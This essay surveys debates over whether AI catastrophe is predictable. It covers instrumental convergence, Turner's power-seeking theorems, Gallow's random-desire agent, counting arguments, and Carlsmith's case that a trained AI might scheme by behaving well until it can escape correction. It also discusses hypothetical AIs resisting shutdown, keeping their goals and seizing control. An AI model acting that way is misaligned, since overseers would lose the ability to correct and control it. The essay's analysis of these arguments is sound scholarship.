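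- A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so its direction changes by an amount that depends on twice that angle. The two paths therefore separate at an angle of 2dθ.
- By the time the balls have travelled a distance L to the next disc, they are about 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2L/R) db.

Each bounce thus multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. Heninger took R as 2 centimetres and L as 5, which makes the factor five. If the error starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if one ball hits a disc in the middle, the other misses it.

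Better equipment doesn't help much. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict only its first three or four bounces, and placing it a million times more precisely would let her predict fewer than nine more. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also limits how far she could improve, because the more precisely she fixed the ball's starting position, the less certain its starting speed would be.

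Heninger concluded that chaos limits how skilled a player can be, because a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he noted that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and sends it back to the flipper. They mostly avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically.

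Several critics thought this undermined his conclusion. In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, one objected that Heninger had calculated what happens on a table with nobody playing. Another quoted a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly because they get tired. If that is right, the twelve-bounce limit barely restricts how well anyone can play.

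The critics mainly argued that controlling something is different from forecasting it. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to look only one bounce ahead, so her errors wouldn't build up. One critic compared this to fusion reactors, where the hot gas is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast but not especially sophisticated control systems didn't keep it in place. A capable agent can also pick plans that don't depend on what it can't predict. Yudkowsky's friend doesn't know which traffic lights will be red on the way to the airport, but he can leave early and take another street if the first is blocked.

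If someone plays rock-paper-scissors by picking completely at random, no opponent, however intelligent, can expect to do better than break even over a long series. The real world is much less predictable than a chessboard, but it also offers many more ways to win. The same critic mentioned a Japanese laboratory that overcomes the randomness in rock-paper-scissors with a high-speed camera and a robot hand quick enough to react to the human player's hand. Another list of suggestions in the discussion, this time for pinball, included dragging the ball around with a magnet, reprogramming the machine and paying a professional to play.

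One of Heninger's defenders made a better argument for a limit. He said that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. Likewise, he argued, an AI would need information and physical equipment before it could do most of the things people fear, and it couldn't get these just by thinking. Someone replied that an AI would only have to beat humans, not physics, and that people who aren't worried are giving AIs as many advantages as they can.

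The difference in starting resources matters more for the comparison with Stockfish than chaos does. Stockfish starts each game with the same pieces as its opponent, while an AI running on a company's computers would start with far fewer resources than humanity has. Elo ratings don't measure how much extra skill would make up for that disadvantage. Very little might be enough if people hand over control of enough factories, laboratories and money. But Yudkowsky and Soares need to argue for this separately, because the two sides in a chess match start out equal.

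### Where the goal comes from

Even if an AI is good enough to get its way, people have to know what it is trying to do to predict what will happen. Yudkowsky stated in 2008 that he could predict the result of Kasparov's games because he knew Kasparov's goals. The rules of chess define what counts as winning, and they guarantee that if one player wins, the other loses. That isn't true of the drive to the airport, where Yudkowsky and his friend both get what they want.

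Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that knowing an AI's goal does not avoid the problem of predicting its behaviour. Some people think there is no need to predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as long as they know the move will bring it closer to winning. They think an AI with the right goals would be safe for the same reason. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that finding out an AI's goals already involves prediction. They support this by examining three things that people might mean by an AI's utility function, a term for how strongly an agent favours each possible outcome.

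Some people use the term only to summarise how a system behaves. On this reading, saying that rabbits desire carrots just means that they tend to eat them. But then an AI wants to hurt people only if it tends to hurt them, so using its utility function to predict whether it will hurt them is circular.

Others think of a utility function as something an AI learns in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers might think it has learned to look for the square, but when they let it out into the world, it gets some red paint and starts painting the ground red. It had learned to favour red ground, and nobody could tell the two goals apart in the labyrinth. To find out which goal a robot has learned, the trainers would have to predict what it will do when it is free.

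The remaining possibility is that engineers build the utility function into the AI directly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this would solve the prediction problem if people knew what had been built in, but they call the idea a technological fantasy. The most promising AI systems learn by reducing a measure of error on their training data, and even if we know how engineers measured the error, we can predict little about what the finished system will do outside that data.

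Predicting an agent's future results from its past ones need not be circular. Someone who has watched a hundred rabbits eat carrots can predict that the next one will too. Arbital describes the same method for agents that are smarter than the observer. If the results of an agent's past actions have a short description, the observer can guess that it describes the agent's goal and expect similar results in future, without being able to predict the agent's next action. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* made a related point about thermostats. Anyone who sees that a room stays at the same temperature while the heating goes on and off at different times can tell that something is controlling the temperature, even without knowing how it works.

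People can sometimes learn a system's goal by watching it, but the labyrinth example shows why this may not work for a superintelligence. The robot's record fitted two goals equally well, and its trainers could have distinguished them only by putting paint in the labyrinth, which they hadn't thought to do. With a superintelligence, people would most want to know what it would do if it could overpower them, and they can't safely give it that ability to find out.

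Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may be too pessimistic about systems that are only partly trained. As a reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* noted, the best chess engines now use neural networks that are largely opaque even to experts. Programmers can still be sure that Stockfish will try to win, because the network only evaluates positions, and an ordinary program uses those evaluations to search for a winning move. It also helps that Stockfish can only play chess. A system that writes software, runs businesses and talks to people could much more easily turn out to have a goal its programmers didn't intend.

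Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to argue only that smarter AIs are more likely to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward", not to predict what a superintelligence would want. By the same reasoning, a smarter AI that was trying to cure every disease would be more likely to succeed. Yudkowsky once hoped to apply the reasoning this way. At the end of his 2008 essay on the airport, he described his specialty as Friendly Artificial Intelligence, and hoped to know enough about such a system to be justified in predicting the consequences without knowing what it would do.

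Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a premise about what an advanced AI would aim at to get from the chess argument to a forecast of catastrophe. They might not have to name a particular goal. Arbital gives the example of an engineer who finds a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. The engineer could guess that the cables carry power from one place to another without knowing what the power is for. Similarly, the idea of instrumental convergence holds that very different goals would all lead an AI to gather resources and stop people from interfering. If so, someone could predict that a superintelligence would do these things without knowing its goal.

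## Whether unknown goals make a bad outcome likely

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what a superintelligence would want, and they think this ignorance is itself a reason for alarm, because training produces goals that nobody can foresee and most possible goals have no place for people. In the online supplement to their book, under the question *Are you just pessimistic?*, they argue that current methods give people very little control over where an AI steers the future, and that "most directions aren't good".

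Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good future for people under a superintelligence is a very specific outcome, and that such an outcome will happen only if whatever has most influence over the future is aiming for it. They compare hopeful stories about superintelligence to a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Somebody could fill a book with stories about how this might happen, but the stories would be no reason to expect it.

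*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses an analogy to natural selection to argue that training would fail to give AIs the goals we intend. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, the book predicts that AIs will have preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food and had many children. It did this by giving them a liking for sweetness and sex, but their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. An observer who knew only what natural selection had rewarded would probably not have predicted either invention. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might come to want something that accompanied helpfulness in training but not afterwards. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, quotes the book's conclusion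 that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

The analogy with natural selection is better evidence that the details of an AI's preferences would surprise us than that the AI would care nothing for people. Natural selection favoured creatures only by how many descendants they left, yet it produced people who mostly eat food and look after their children. Engineers can examine a network, change its training examples and try again, though they have had far less time than natural selection had.

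### Why a strange goal might be dangerous

An AI with an odd goal might still leave everyone alone. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would share some intermediate aims. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, lists the shared aims that Bostrom predicted: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers. It might also have reason to harm people, because they might switch it off and because it could use the atoms in their bodies.

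In a very simple model, we can predict an agent's choice without knowing its goal. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. The first leads to outcome A. The second leads to a room where the agent can choose between B, C and D. We know nothing about its preferences, so we assume that the values it places on the four outcomes are drawn independently at random from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome then has a 1 in 4 chance of being its favourite. The agent takes the first door only if its favourite is A, so it takes the second with probability 3/4. If the second door leads to n outcomes, the probability is n/(n + 1).

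The agent has to be able to choose between B, C and D after it goes through the second door. If that door led to one of them at random, the agent would compare the value of A with the average value of B, C and D. It would then choose each door half the time, as long as the randomly drawn values are equally likely to fall above or below their mean by any given amount.

If the first door represents letting people switch the agent off and the second represents staying on, the model suggests that an agent with unknown goals will probably resist shutdown.

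### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version of this result. They used a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, and a discount rate sets how much later rewards count.

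They defined an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can stay or move permanently to another state has more power, because it can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3.

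To show that most reward functions favour keeping options open, Turner and colleagues matched reward functions in pairs. An agent might face a fork where the options on the right include a copy of everything on the left, plus some extras. For any reward function that makes it better to go left, swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right gives a reward function that makes it better to go right. So going right is better under at least as many reward functions as going left, and the extra options mean it is better under more.

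They also considered agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Under most reward functions, a given state is not the best place for such an agent to stay forever if it could settle in several others. In their Pac-Man example, they kept the game's rules but replaced the score with arbitrary rewards. Most of these rewards still made it best to avoid the nearest ghost, because being eaten leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. They concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if physically able to.

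The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite models where the agent can see everything relevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks don't fit these models and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also give no formal account of when an agent that seeks power takes it from others.

Turner and colleagues' use of "most" matters more for predicting catastrophe, because it gives equal weight to every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. They note that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so some arrangements are much more likely than others. The theorem describes possible reward functions and doesn't predict which ones companies will end up with.

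### An agent with random desires

Gallow asked how much of Bostrom's argument would hold if an AI's desires were random. He imagined a superintelligence called Sia, who assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Gallow proved that in any one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. But he found three biases when she has more than two options or makes several decisions in a row.

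One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. When an act has many possible results, the good and bad ones partly cancel out, so its value is close to the average. The value of an act with a nearly certain result can be much higher or lower, so that act is more likely to be the best option. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities that Sia chooses each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would leave less to chance, since the result might depend on how people fought back.

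Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires now would guarantee that she picks the first. She then compares three futures: keeping her desires and taking the first prize, keeping them and taking the second, or changing them and taking the first. If the values of all three futures come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

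Finally, Sia favours choices that lead to more choices. In Gallow's example, she plays a game in which each day she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. She will probably wait on the first day, for the same reason that the agent with two doors usually picks the second.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. Pulling the trigger can lead to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to pull it. The game is contrived, since an agent usually has more choices if it survives, but it shows that a bias towards keeping options open need not be a bias towards survival.

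He concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also warned against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that comparing acts in pairs ignores how many plans begin the same way. Suppose Sia has twenty plans, of which nineteen begin with getting money, and each is equally likely to be her favourite. In any pair, she is equally likely to prefer either plan, but there is a 95 per cent chance that she will start by getting money. Gallow reasons in the same way about waiting for a prize, so he could accept this. The disagreement is about whether a superintelligence's decisions would look like this, and assuming that its desires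 are random doesn't settle that. They may look like this if it wants to build something enormous, since most plans for that require energy and materials. But Gallow points out that an AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by hoarding resources.

### Wanting power and going after it

Power can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort and risk of pursuing it. Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's account, that certain things would help with many goals and that intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. David Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail.

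Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with only minor drawbacks. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is already making assumptions about the agent's desires. This is right about drawbacks such as lost time, which an agent with random desires might mind a great deal. But the chance of failure is different, because a more capable agent is by definition more likely to succeed at what it tries.

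An AI might also want power without wanting it enough to kill for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare it to nation states, which seek power but don't destroy all their competitors, and may care at least a little about people in other countries. But states also have to worry that their rivals will retaliate, and a superintelligence might not. The comparison is therefore reassuring only if the AI cares about people to some degree, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would.

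Philosophers have even disputed whether an agent should try to keep its goals, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that rationality doesn't require this. An agent is instrumentally rational if it takes the means to the goals it has, and it can do that even if it abandons a goal. This may be right about rationality, but it is less useful for predicting what an AI will do. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist next year can see today that changing its goal would mean fewer of them, and may try to keep the goal for that reason, whether or not rationality requires it to.

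### How to divide up the possibilities

An inference from the number of things an AI could want to what it will want is a counting argument. The post *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of these arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. This relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally probable if we have no reason to think one is more likely than another.

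But the rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose an AI has taken control of the world and we know nothing about what it wants. What is the probability that people survive?

- Either they survive or they don't, so the probability is 1/2.
- The AI might kill them on purpose, kill them as a side effect of something else, or let them live, so the probability is 1/3.
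- The AI might devote the planet to any of a hundred projects, only one of which involves living people, so the probability is 1/100.

Each answer follows correctly from the rule. An optimist could just as easily list ninety-nine ways for people to survive and one way for them to die, and get a 99/100 chance of survival. People do reason this way. In a discussion of *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, one commenter put the long-run chance of doom at around one half "for sheer lack of evidence either way".

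The model with two doors has the same weakness. The agent chose the second door with probability 3/4 because we counted B, C and D as separate outcomes with independent values. If the agent doesn't care about the differences between them, the probability falls to 1/2. If B, C and D each come in thirty-three versions that the agent values independently, it rises to 99/100. We can't tell which figure is right without knowing which differences the agent cares about, and the model was meant to work without that knowledge.

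Dice don't have this problem, because people make them to land on each side equally often. But Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the principle fails even for dice if we apply it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI's goals were a separate component that drove its behaviour, his proposal might allow us to treat all goals as equally likely. Belrose and Pope think goals are just a way of describing patterns in behaviour, in which case the behaviour explains the goals and there is no separate set of goals to count.

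In the podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (MLST, 2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity because it could develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram, a computer scientist, accepted that there might be risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky feared. They also discussed whether an arbitrary goal would, on average, be lethal. By one listener's account, Wolfram compared the range of possible goals to mollusc shells, which come in every possible shape, each of which ends up with some role in its environment. On this view, AI systems with randomly chosen goals would fill different roles, as species in an ecosystem do, rather than act as a united force.

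The comparison assumes that no mollusc can take over the sea. If one AI could overpower everyone else, its goal would matter far more than those of a thousand harmless AIs. But Yudkowsky would still have to explain how to average over all goals, and the principle of indifference doesn't provide a unique way to do it.

Wolfram made a more useful point a year later in his *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), that a modern neural network would just do "some random computation" if someone scrambled the numbers inside it. The networks that people use are a special case, because their makers have set them up to match the way humans think, so they are nothing like a random sample of possible minds.

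### The argument that would rule out learning

Belrose and Pope were replying to a worry about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it secretly has another goal and wants to escape correction. In a report on scheming, the researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out a counting argument for expecting it. On this argument, an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer could score well with almost any long-term goal, since it would behave well in order to get its way later. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training is likely to produce one.

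Belrose and Pope constructed a parallel argument that neural networks can never learn anything general. A network that has learned a real pattern has to give the right answers to questions it hasn't seen, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers to those questions. There are far more ways to memorise than to learn the pattern, so the argument implies that training should always produce networks that memorise.

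They illustrated this with a network that other researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of those assignments get all 992 right. Almost none of these do even moderately well on the remaining problems. If training had picked one of them at random, the network would have had essentially no chance of learning to add, but it did learn to solve new addition problems.

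Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks exist by deliberately rewarding networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else, and many were very similar to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope also report that larger networks, which have even more ways to go wrong, usually generalise better than smaller ones. So training strongly favours some networks over others, and we can learn little about which it will find by counting the possibilities.

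Some of the essay's readers objected that avoiding memorisation looks easier in hindsight than it was. Researchers once had good reason to worry that networks would memorise, and they worked hard on methods to prevent it. They could develop those methods because they saw the failures and tried again, but with a sufficiently capable scheming AI they might not get a second attempt.

Testing a network on new examples reveals whether it has only memorised the old ones, but a schemer would pass such tests because it could predict what its trainers wanted to see. Success on new addition problems therefore shows that training doesn't select networks at random, but it can't show that training avoids schemers. Researchers have to study the dispositions of trained systems directly to find that out.

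Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a "hazy" version of his argument more convincing, which is only that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. They replied that people could once have said the same about models memorising their training data. That is true, and it would have been reasonable to say so before anyone had the evidence. The hazy argument is a reason to investigate scheming, but it doesn't come close to showing that scheming is the likely result.

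Gyges thinks the whole case for inevitable doom rests on counting possible minds, and compares it to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that hardly any possible proteins work and conclude that evolution could never have found one. They ignore that natural selection keeps what works and that working proteins tend to resemble one another. Developers likewise build each AI from human data and from what they learned about earlier systems, so they never draw a mind at random from all possible minds. Gyges grants that this doesn't show training for good values is easy, since some values that concern people are very bad for them.

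This is a strong objection to the words "vanishingly unlikely", which make little sense unless most of the possibilities are roughly equally probable. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with evolution, because natural selection isn't a random draw either, and it still gave people tastes that diverged from what it had rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares can stop counting possibilities and argue that training will go wrong in the same way, but they then have to show how far wrong it would go.

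### How close is close enough

A trained goal can differ from the intended one and still be close to it. The labyrinth robot, for example, learned to seek red ground, which was close to the goal its trainers had in mind. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI's goals may not have to match ours exactly. People disagree about values even after careful thought, and the same person might reach different conclusions after reflecting in a different way. Human values therefore span a range, and an AI whose values fell within it need be no worse for us than a future run by other people. To predict catastrophe, someone has to estimate how much an AI's values would differ from ours and how large a difference would be enough to cause one.

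Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If an AI learned all of them except our dislike of boredom, for example, it might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that trained systems don't make this kind of mistake. Even in 2022, image generators trained on photographs almost never left the nose out of a face, as a child drawing from memory might. She suggests that an AI that learned her values as well as these systems learned faces might act on them better than she does.

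However, an image generator only has to produce a typical face. A powerful AI might search for whatever scores highest by its own standards, and such a search tends to find the places where those standards are wrong. Belrose and Pope's own example is a hospital computer that considers many plans for an operation and picks the one a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it considered enough plans, they say, it might recommend that staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They use the example to show that such a system wouldn't blackmail or hack anyone, which seems right. But the patient still doesn't get the operation, and the hospital is safe only because its staff can ignore the computer.

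Grace recognises that her argument would fail if training produced an AI that only pretended to share our values, since its real values could be almost anything. She also gives reasons why an AI with the wrong values might not try to take over. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend time acquiring resources to invest in better chess. Seizing control of the world makes sense mainly for goals that extend far into the future. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so companies may have little reason to train AIs to plan that far ahead, although training could produce such long-term goals by accident.

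An AI might also pursue a goal without pursuing it relentlessly. Grace imagines a system that behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans, forecasts and looks for savings, but it doesn't invent a technology to control customers' brains, because that isn't the kind of behaviour it learned. Turner and colleagues' theorem is about optimal policies, which always get as much reward as possible, so it doesn't cover a system that regularly passes up better ways to reach its goal.

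## The view that unpredictability undercuts forecasts of catastrophe

Every step in these arguments about goals can be disputed, but the economist Tyler Cowen thinks it is a mistake to dispute them one at a time. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, first published on his blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023, he instead recommended "radical agnosticism", by which he meant treating every specific scenario as unlikely.

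### Printing, fossil fuels and fire

Cowen's evidence is mostly historical. Nobody who saw the first printing presses had much idea what they would lead to. Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but Cowen also connects it with the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks people were just as ignorant about the effects of fossil fuels and fire. In his view, people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical new technology, but nobody is good at predicting even its medium-term effects.

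Cowen also thinks that long discussion makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than how things hold together. It is much easier to explain how a city might starve than how bread reaches all its shops every morning, because thousands of people share that work and each knows only a small part of it. Someone who spends years imagining the future from scratch will therefore think of many more ways for it to end than to carry on. He says such people talk themselves into "an illusion of predictability".

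He mocks nine-part arguments based on eight new concepts, and the arithmetic supports him if an argument needs all nine parts. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each step, given the steps before it, should be only about 13 per cent sure of the conclusion, since 0.8⁹ is about 0.13. But there may be more than one way to reach the same conclusion. With five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with about a 13 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 51 per cent.

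The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Cowen's essay paragraph by paragraph, expects that if people create something faster and more intelligent than themselves that can also copy itself, they will lose control of the future by default, even if many details of any particular story are wrong. But the routes to catastrophe he has in mind are far from independent. Most of them require an AI that has goals incompatible with human survival and is able to achieve them, so a mistake about either the goals or the ability would weaken all of those routes at once.

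Mowshowitz also disputes the history. He suspects that people in 1440 could have made some very good broad predictions about printing. Someone watching the first fires might have predicted that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, and destroy much of what other animals depended on. That forecast would have been correct about the outcome without predicting the steps that led to it. Such forecasts are easier to write in hindsight, but Cowen's evidence is also thin, because he doesn't name anyone who tried to predict the effects of printing and failed.

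His examples also concern what people did with an invention, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about what the invention itself will do. One commenter on Mowshowitz's reply pointed out that engineers can tell that a certain design of nuclear power station might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. This is a good answer to the idea that nobody can say anything about a new technology in advance. But engineers know the physics of a reactor and can inspect its plans, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligence.

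### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Cowen hints at a philosophical basis for his view when he urges readers to listen to their inner Popperian. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because discoveries affect it and people cannot know in advance what they will discover.

The physicist David Deutsch explained this argument to the podcaster Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. Suppose someone in 1900 had tried to predict how people would produce energy in the twentieth century. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could be a source of power. To predict nuclear energy, the forecaster would have needed knowledge that nobody yet had. Even if he had somehow known about nuclear power, he might have concluded that people would stop burning so much coal and that the climate would be safe. He would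 have been wrong, because he couldn't have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

The contradiction arises only if the forecaster has to know the content of the discovery. People can sometimes guess that a discovery is coming without being able to make it themselves. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. His example shows that Popper's logic doesn't rule out such guesses, but it doesn't make them reliable, since novelists have also described many inventions that never arrived.

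Deutsch doesn't reject all forecasts. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which doesn't. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to change while still accounting for the facts. He admires Jules Verne's argument that there must be land at the South Pole, because icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and Verne believed there were far more icebergs in the south than in the north. Deutsch also praises a book that predicted the collapse of the Soviet Union by about 1984. Its critics thought it arrogant, but it gave reasons why the system couldn't last, and by Deutsch's reckoning it was off by only five years.

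The second example is awkward for Cowen because it is a medium-term forecast of a whole society's collapse. It also shows that Deutsch's distinction cannot settle the question about AI on its own. People who expect catastrophe do offer an explanation, which is instrumental convergence. The explanation may be poor, and there are good objections to it. But anyone who wants to call the forecast a prophecy has to make those objections first, which is the sort of argument Cowen hoped to avoid.

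Deutsch is much more hostile to putting numbers on such forecasts. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Deutsch told Walker that people absolutely should not use figures like this to decide which dangers matter most. He makes an exception for risks that can be calculated from a good explanation, such as the chance of a collision with an object from the asteroid belt. If he is right, nobody is entitled to say that AI has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, or that the chance is one in a million.

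Deutsch is nevertheless optimistic about new technology and wants people to invent faster. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that contains mostly harmless white balls and perhaps a black one that destroys civilisation. Deutsch replies that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because general scientific knowledge helps people deal with dangers they haven't yet thought of. He points out that no civilisation has ever perished from too much science, while many perished because they didn't know enough about hygiene or irrigation.

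One of Deutsch's admirers applies this to AI by comparing forecasts of doom to those of Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply. On this view, pessimists project the growth of AI into the future but assume that nobody will learn how to make it safe. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reasons that way. But new knowledge can also make AI more dangerous, and a discovery about safety helps only if it comes in time. We can't tell from Popper's argument which kind of discovery will come first.

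Deutsch himself doesn't infer that humanity is safe. He told the writer Sam Harris, in *Finding Our Way*, that people know in principle how civilisation and our species could survive, but that there is no guarantee either will. His calm about AI seems to rest instead on a claim about how intelligence works. According to the summary of a talk in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, he sees no sign that artificial general intelligence is imminent and denies that progress in AI is progress towards it. The lack of signs offers limited comfort, since by his own account there was no sign of nuclear energy in 1900.

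### Processes with no shortcut

Wolfram's computational irreducibility is a different reason people can't predict the future, and it would apply even if nobody ever discovered anything new. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a century without following it day by day, but an irreducible process has no such shortcut.

A very simple program that Wolfram studied in the 1980s illustrates this. It starts with a row of cells that are all white except for a black one in the middle, and makes each new row from the one above. A new cell is black if the cell above and to the left is black, or if at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black, but not if both conditions hold. The cells down the middle of the pattern are black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continue in no obvious order. The usual way to find the colour of the millionth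 one is to work through all the rows before it.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram explains the lack of a shortcut for prediction by what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. A person, a computer and a simple program all perform computations, and he thinks none of these computations is more sophisticated than the others. An observer therefore has no general way to predict what a system will do faster than the system does it. Even a superintelligence would face this limit when it tried to predict the world or people.

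But an irreducible system always has some predictable features. In the program above, the outermost cell on the left is black in every row. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) calls such features pockets of reducibility and says there are infinitely many. People disagree about whether humanity's survival is one of these features, and the theory doesn't settle it.

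Wolfram doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He says nobody can write rules that guarantee an AI will never do anything bad, because surprises will always be possible. In his view, the only systematic way to avoid them is to stop the system from using the full power of computation. A year later he told Mangu-Ward (2024), in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, that an AI restricted to what people can predict "can't do very much".

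Wolfram also thought in 2023 that ChatGPT did mostly shallow computation. Data passes through its network once for each piece of text it produces, and irreducibility needs a system that can keep feeding its results back into itself. Chatbots do this to some extent because they take their own earlier text as input, but Wolfram doubted that this mattered much in practice. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which feeds back much more of their output, so the limit he described probably matters less now.

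Wolfram describes irreducibility as "coming to the rescue" when he asks whether AI will end badly. He argues that no system can be the best at everything, because for any achievement, some possible program would exceed it. He therefore expects an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner, rather than the outcome some people fear, in which one AI improves itself until it dominates everything else.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the program that would beat a dominant AI may exist only as a mathematical possibility, and it can't help anyone unless somebody finds and runs it. An AI also wouldn't have to be the best at everything to overpower humanity, just as humans drove many species to extinction without being the best possible hunters. And an ecosystem can be stable even if some of its original species have died out. Wolfram concedes that his ecosystem might not arrive in the short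 term, that the current concentration of AI in a few systems carries some danger, and that AIs might inherit a drive to win from the people they learn from. His forecast of an eventual balance is also the kind of forecast that Cowen says nobody can make.

### The approaching starship

Scott Alexander quickly replied to Cowen's essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* names the mistake of concluding that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, but it would be odd to conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

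Alexander says he can't tell what the best version of Cowen's argument is, so he considers three. In one, Cowen relies on a low base rate: hardly anything kills humanity, so we need strong evidence before we expect AI to do it, and nobody has strong evidence in such an uncertain situation. Alexander objects that there is no base rate for alien starships or for machines more intelligent than people, because neither has ever appeared.

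In another version of the argument, Cowen is counting scenarios, so if we die in only one of a hundred possible futures, the risk is 1 per cent. Alexander applies this to the starship, whose aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, settle on Venus, or buy some uranium and leave. By thinking up enough harmless visits, he could make the calculated risk as small as he liked. The method works only if the scenarios are equally likely and equally specific, and they aren't. Belrose and Pope found the same fault in counting arguments for doom, and it is just as serious when the argument favours safety.

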